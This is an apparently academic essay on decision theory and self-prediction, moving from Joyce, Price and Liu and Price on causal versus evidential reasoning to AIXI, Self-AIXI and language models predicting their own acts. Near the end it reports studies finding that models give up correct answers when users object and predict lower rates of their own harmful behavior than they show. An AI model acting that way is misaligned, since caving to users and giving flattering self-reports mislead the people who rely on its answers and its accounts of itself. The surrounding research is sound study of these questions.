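Joyce thinks you may rationally do either at this point. He prefers constrained updating, and concludes that CDT recommends leaning toward refraining. But he admits he has no principled argument against free updating, under which you would lean toward shooting. So his case for taking your act credence into account is clearer than his case for any particular value of it.

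Whichever act you then pick, you may immediately have evidence that the other would have been better. Joyce accepts that you will regret your choice, but sees nothing wrong with this when every option would lead to regret.

Death in Damascus is another unstable case. Death has predicted which city a traveler will be in and will be waiting there, and the trip from Damascus to Aleppo would itself leave the traveler slightly worse off. In the version in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), the simple evidentialist stays in Damascus, because Death will probably be in whichever city she chooses and staying avoids that loss. Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, who both treat deliberation as repeated updating, would have the traveler leave with probability 0.474.

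Some causalists also use act credences to answer other objections. Adam Elga argued that CDT gives bad advice to someone who is confident that the laws of nature are deterministic. He considered two bets, one on whether a theory of those laws is true and one that works like Newcomb's problem, and showed that no single set of credences gives the causalist the answers she wants in both. Fusco replies that the agent needn't use the same credences for both bets. As she deliberates about each, her confidence about what she will do changes, and this changes her credences about the world. A causalist who accepted DCOP could not give this reply.

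### Is the dispute still about words?

Murder Lesion is a problem for the claim that the dispute over DCOP is mostly about words. CDT favors shooting if your credence in the lesion is below 0.5 and refraining if it is above 0.5. If you have no act credence, you can't have a credence in the lesion, since you could use your conditional credences of 0.75 and 0.125 to derive an act credence from it. CDT then gives no advice. So a causalist who accepts DCOP and one who rejects it may disagree about whether CDT gives any advice in this case.

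Liu and Price distinguish a whole deliberation from its single steps, which helps with this. Even if you make no prediction within a step, you can take your leaning toward shooting as evidence of the lesion before the next step, and this gives Joyce most of what he needs.

Joyce's account of the end of deliberation also fits Liu and Price's view fairly well. Joyce treats act credences as plain predictions until you reach equilibrium. At that point, they measure the strength of your motives instead. If you end up at 0.4, you should think that people with your motives shoot 40% of the time, but you needn't think it 40% likely that *you* will shoot. A defender of DCOP would say something close to this about the moment of choice.

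The distinction helps less with the first step, because your initial credence of 0.28 comes from statistics about other people, not from a half-formed intention you have noticed in yourself. Constrained updating also relies on those statistics throughout, since it keeps your credence that you will shoot between 0.1 and 0.7. This is hard to reconcile with Joyce's own evidential autonomy thesis (EAT), which lets a deliberating agent ignore such evidence, and harder still with Liu and Price's view that she can't use it. Free updating has no such limits, but Joyce likes it less.

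So Liu and Price's diagnosis works better for the diner than for Murder Lesion. Everyone agrees that the diner should order white, whatever they call her growing confidence that she will. In Murder Lesion, the parties disagree about what evidence you should consider before you shoot, and the answer can change what you should do.

### Opposite lessons from autonomy

When Joyce introduced EAT, he quoted Price as holding a similar view, that an agent treats her free actions as "probabilistically independent of everything except their effects". But Price uses this idea to defend EDT, while Joyce uses EAT to argue against EDT.

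A medical case illustrates Price's defense of evidential decision theory (EDT). Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. EDT seems to imply that you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the gene. But if you treat your choice as independent of its causes, smoking is no evidence that you have the gene, and EDT no longer implies that you shouldn't smoke. Liu and Price add that Price's earlier defense of EDT relied on the claim that predictions about one's own choice are unstable.

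In *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?*, Joyce (2007) replies to Jeffrey, who had come to think that Newcomb problems are not decisions. Jeffrey argued that people who face them have so much evidence linking their acts to the state of the world that they can't see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce answers that the evidence an agent creates by making up her mind outweighs that evidence, so she can see herself as free. He concludes that Newcomb's problem is a real decision, and he thinks EDT gets it wrong.

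They can draw opposite conclusions because they apply autonomy to different credences. EAT is about P(A), the agent's credence that she will act. Price also needs a claim about P(S|A), that her act is not evidence about its own causes, and this doesn't follow from EAT. With free updating in Murder Lesion, your credence that you will shoot can take any value, but your credence in the lesion given that you shoot stays at 0.75. If we took Price's sentence literally, that credence would be 0.3, the same as your credence given that you refrain. Shooting would then have a value of 4 under EDT, so an evidentialist would shoot.

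EAT alone therefore doesn't settle the choice between EDT and CDT. You can be free to make up your mind regardless of the statistics and still think that pulling the trigger would be evidence that you have the lesion.

Price (2011) argues that beliefs about causes are really beliefs about what an agent's acts are evidence for, from her own point of view. He recommends taking one box in the classic Newcomb's problem. If taking one box is evidence that the million is there, he thinks the agent can say that she would have found the box empty if she had taken both. Price and Liu (2018) point out in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* that CDT would also recommend one box if declining the $1,000 caused the predictor to have put the million there. Most causalists would say that Price has changed the meaning of "cause". He lets them keep the usual meaning, but thinks CDT then gives bad advice in such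 cases.

Price's test is to imagine assigning people at random to follow EDT or CDT. If the evidentialists still end up richer, he recommends taking one box. If they don't, the agent's choice was never evidence of the relevant kind, and EDT agrees with CDT. Neal describes realistic predictors who sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and predict that each person will choose as most people in her category do. With such a predictor, the evidentialists in Price's test presumably wouldn't end up richer, since random assignment would break the link between a person's category and her choice. Price should therefore agree with Neal that people should take both boxes in these cases.

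Neal thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts. Someone deciding could not then tell whether she was the real person or the simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box. In that case Neal recommends taking only one box, as Price does, but for a causal reason.

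## What happens when an artificial agent predicts its own actions?

A programmer can build a predictor of an agent's behavior into the agent itself. When Liu and Price combined Siri's forecasts with a man's credences, DCOP failed for the two together but not for the man alone. So whether DCOP holds for an artificial agent depends on whether its built-in predictor counts as part of the agent.

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price argue that whether Siri is part of the agent depends on authority, not location. Siri is not part of the agent because it shares no responsibility for the results of the man's deliberation, and moving it from his pocket to his skull would not change that. They compare the case to tennis, where players can appeal to Hawk-Eye, a camera system that makes the final ruling on whether a ball was in. While everyone waits for the ruling, someone could ask Siri to predict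 it. Siri is not part of the umpiring if Hawk-Eye's ruling would override its answer. If the rules let Siri's judgment replace Hawk-Eye's, Siri would be part of the umpiring, but it would then be giving the ruling, not predicting it. Liu and Price don't mind if someone calls the man and his phone an "extended agent", as long as it is clear that DCOP was never about agents of that kind.

This test is harder to apply to a predictor that influences a choice without settling it, and some artificial agents have predictors like that.

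### Bob and the prediction machine

The philosopher Amanda Askell discusses a predictor that influences a choice in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), which cites Liu and Price. In her example, a machine predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. It is just as accurate about Bob unless he sees the prediction, in which case he defies it. If the predicted chance that he will do something is at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and if it is lower, he does.

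Suppose the machine has to show Bob a probability that he will raise his hand. If it shows 0.5 or more, he keeps his hand down, so the correct probability is 0. If it shows anything lower, he raises his hand, so the correct probability is 1. So no number it shows can match the probability that results from showing it. The closest it can get is 0.5, which is off by 0.5.

More information about Bob wouldn't help, because the problem is the sudden jump in his rule at 50%. If he raised his hand with probability 1 − p instead, the machine could show him 0.5 and be right. Askell rules this out by assuming that Bob's way of deciding involves no chance.

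She tentatively concludes that deliberation *limits* prediction, meaning that we can't always predict what a free agent will do, even if we know everything about her and her situation. This is weaker than DCOP because it allows agents to predict many of their own choices, but it also applies to predictions by other people. The case seems to support the narrower claim that nobody can give Bob himself a correct prediction. Once the machine has shown Bob 0.9, a researcher who knows his rule can be confident that he will keep his hand down, as long as she doesn't tell him.

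The situation changes if Bob is his own predictor, because his prediction can change whenever he changes his mind, while the machine's number stays on the screen as he acts against it. Suppose he expects to raise his hand, and so decides not to. If he notices this decision, he will expect to keep his hand down, so by his rule he will decide to raise it. He could go back and forth forever, or act before he updates his prediction, which will then be wrong. Askell also considers the possibility that Bob can't help forming an accurate prediction between forming an intention and acting on it. He could then never act against his own predictions.

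That possibility fits Ramsey's account, in which Bob's belief about what he will do comes from his intention, so it comes too late to be a reason for that intention. But Askell also uses Bob to question Joyce's claim that it is always fallacious to use an act's likelihood to decide whether to do it. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, including his own, she sees no fallacy in his taking them into account. Liu and Price could reply, as they do about someone who acts to prove an earlier prediction right, that Bob is acting on the fact that he made the prediction, not on how likely the act is.

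### AIXI and Self-AIXI

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent, AIXI, that learns about its environment by considering every environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run it. AIXI predicts what it will observe by

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a).

Here h is the history of AIXI's acts and observations so far, a is a possible next act, and e is the observation and reward that follow. The sum is over possible environments ν, and w(ν | h) is the weight AIXI gives each one after h. The act a appears only to the right of the bar, so AIXI assigns a probability to each observation given each act, but no probability to the act itself.

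AIXI chooses the act with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will also choose optimally at every later step. DCOP is true of AIXI by design, though Hutter was not responding to Levi. AIXI has degrees of belief in results given acts, which is what Ramsey said a deliberating agent needs. It has no probabilities for its current act or its later ones, so it goes further than DCOP requires.

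*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant called Self-AIXI that does predict its own behavior. It uses a second weighted average, ζ, over *policies*, which are rules for choosing acts. Policies that better fit its past acts get more weight, and ζ(a | h) is the probability it gives to doing a after h. To choose an act, Self-AIXI works out how much reward each option would lead to if its later acts followed ζ, and picks the act that would lead to the most.

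Suppose AIXI and Self-AIXI can each stay put for a reward of 5 or enter a room with two buttons, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing. AIXI assumes it would press the better button, so it values entering at 10 and goes in. If ζ gives only a 0.3 probability of pressing the better button, Self-AIXI values entering at 0.3 × 10 = 3 and stays put. Similarly, someone might not call her mother because she expects to say something cruel.

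Self-AIXI predicts its later acts but maximizes over the present one, which is very close to Ramsey's restriction, except that ζ also gives a probability for the present act. Self-AIXI does not use this probability to choose. If it were in the room, it would press the better button even though ζ gave that act a probability of only 0.3. It uses the probability afterward, when it compares what it did with what each policy predicted and adjusts the policies' weights. Joyce's description of act credences as "a kind of epiphenomena" would therefore fit how Self-AIXI chooses, but these credences do affect how it learns.

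Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. They also tested simplified versions of the two agents, and the simplified Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two. The room example shows why the proof needs assumptions. If Self-AIXI never goes in, it never learns that it would press the better button. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that some of the assumptions are unjustified and proposes that Self-AIXI sometimes act at random. Self-AIXI would then occasionally enter the room, press the better button and correct its prediction.

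### When an agent's own acts are evidence

Other agents use one model to predict both their observations and their acts. A *sequence model*, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a sequence. If it learns from records of an expert at work, it can predict what the expert will do next and produce its own acts by following those predictions.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, showed how this can go wrong. A fast-food chatbot might happen to produce the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then treat it as evidence that they are. In their main example, there is a prize in one of two boxes and a frog in the other. Each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from watching. When it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there:

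P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

Now the model has to choose a box without any information about where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 0.5 and picks one at random. If it then applies the same formula to its own act, it gives finding the prize a probability of 1, whichever box it picked, although the real probability is 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the model's own acts as *interventions*, which can change what happens next but provide no evidence about what was already true. The model's probability that the prize is in box 1 then stays at 0.5 when it opens the box, and changes only when it observes what is inside.

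This resembles Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis (EAT) but concerns different credences. EAT lets an agent ignore evidence about what she will do. Ortega and colleagues' model keeps its probability of opening each box, and even uses it to choose, but leaves out the evidence that its act would provide about the boxes. That is closer to Price's claim that an agent treats her free acts as independent of everything except their effects.

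The example doesn't count against EDT, though. The model errs by applying the expert's statistics to itself. The expert's choice is evidence about the prize because the expert knows where it is. The model lacks that information, so its choice isn't evidence. An evidentialist who kept this in mind would also arrive at 0.5.

Sometimes an agent's act is evidence about the rest of the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a theory of agents that use this evidence. Each of the agent's hypotheses is about a whole universe, including the agent itself. When the agent acts, it can rule out universes in which it would have done something else.

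One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of it. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to a universe in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. Given that it cooperates, only the first is possible, so cooperating is worth 3. By the same reasoning, defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates. If it treated its act as an intervention, it would think its copy 50% likely to cooperate whatever it did. Cooperating would then be worth 1.5 and defecting 3, so it would defect. The evidential agent reasons as the deluded model did about the boxes, but with good reason, because its copy runs the same program.

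Meulemans and colleagues connect their design to EDT and CDT. It also bears on DCOP, because the agents need credences about their own acts. The agents use the textbook definition of conditional credence, which gives no value for acts with probability 0, so Meulemans and colleagues require every act to have a probability above 0 at all times. This requirement resembles Levi's view that an agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, but these agents can meet it by giving some weight to a universe in which their acts are random.

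Such an agent predicts its own acts accurately if it has enough experience and its hypotheses include the true universe. It can therefore have a well-founded probability for an act while deciding whether to do it. A defender of DCOP could reply, with Liu and Price, that this prediction has no authority over the choice and so does not belong to the agent. But Meulemans and colleagues also describe a simpler version that, like Self-AIXI, uses predictions of its later acts to choose its present one. The same model predicts both the present act and the later ones, so it would be odd to count only the predictions of later acts as the agent's own.

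### Language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and a program then picks one. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, treat these probabilities as a policy and the words as acts. If "red" has a probability of 0.7 and the program picks words in proportion to their probabilities, the model will write "red" 70% of the time. But is the 0.7 a credence about what the model will do, or only a disposition to do it?

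While a model is learning from human text, the probability it gives to "red" works like a credence. It can be too high or too low, and training corrects it. When the model writes, that probability determines how often "red" comes up, so it can't be wrong in the same way. This makes it a little like Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs, but "disposition" still seems the better word, since a diner can order red on 70% of her visits without having any opinion about how often she does. Ramsey did think of credences as dispositions, but he meant dispositions to bet on a proposition, not to make it true.

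A model can also state a prediction in words, and that prediction can be wrong. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that learn to list their next several acts, starting with the one they take "right now". Ramsey's restriction rules out a prediction of that first act. But the instruction begins "Plan ahead", so it is a request for a decision as much as for a forecast, rather like the second question Liu and Price's host asks at breakfast.

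Researchers have tested how well models predict their own behavior, though to study introspection rather than DCOP. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine evaluations and twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, in various school and university subjects, then asked the model to predict the rate for each subject. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates across all evaluations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

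| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behavior | 0.53 |

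The models therefore predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. They also gave lower rates of harmful behavior when asked about themselves. In Hájek's example, the diner has all the waiter's evidence and more, but these models showed little sign of having any extra evidence. The results don't test DCOP directly, because the questions were about patterns of behavior rather than a choice the model was making at the time.

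Blandfort and Pawar also trained each of four models on records of its own behavior. This improved some of the models' predictions but also changed how they behaved, so the predictions partly described their behavior before the training. Bob's predictions also change what he does, but unlike Bob, these models don't follow a rule of doing the opposite of what they predict, so further training might make their predictions and behavior match.

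Naphade and colleagues got a more positive result with narrower questions. They asked models to predict, without first reasoning in writing, details such as a particular word in their answer or their choice in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Blandfort and Pawar's explanation of their own results might account for the difference. They suggest that the computation that produces a single answer can also represent facts about that answer, but that no single computation represents how a model behaves across many situations.

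In an earlier study of the same kind, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations, and found that each model predicted itself better than other models trained on its behavior did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 reply by Song and colleagues, who argued that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself.

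*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses another explanation, that a model may work out its answer internally and then report the feature it was asked about. Naphade and colleagues banned written reasoning to prevent this, but a model may still do it internally. A model that does this is doing something like what Moran describes, answering "what will I say?" by working out what to say. Its success would not be evidence that an agent can predict a choice by the theoretical route while making it.
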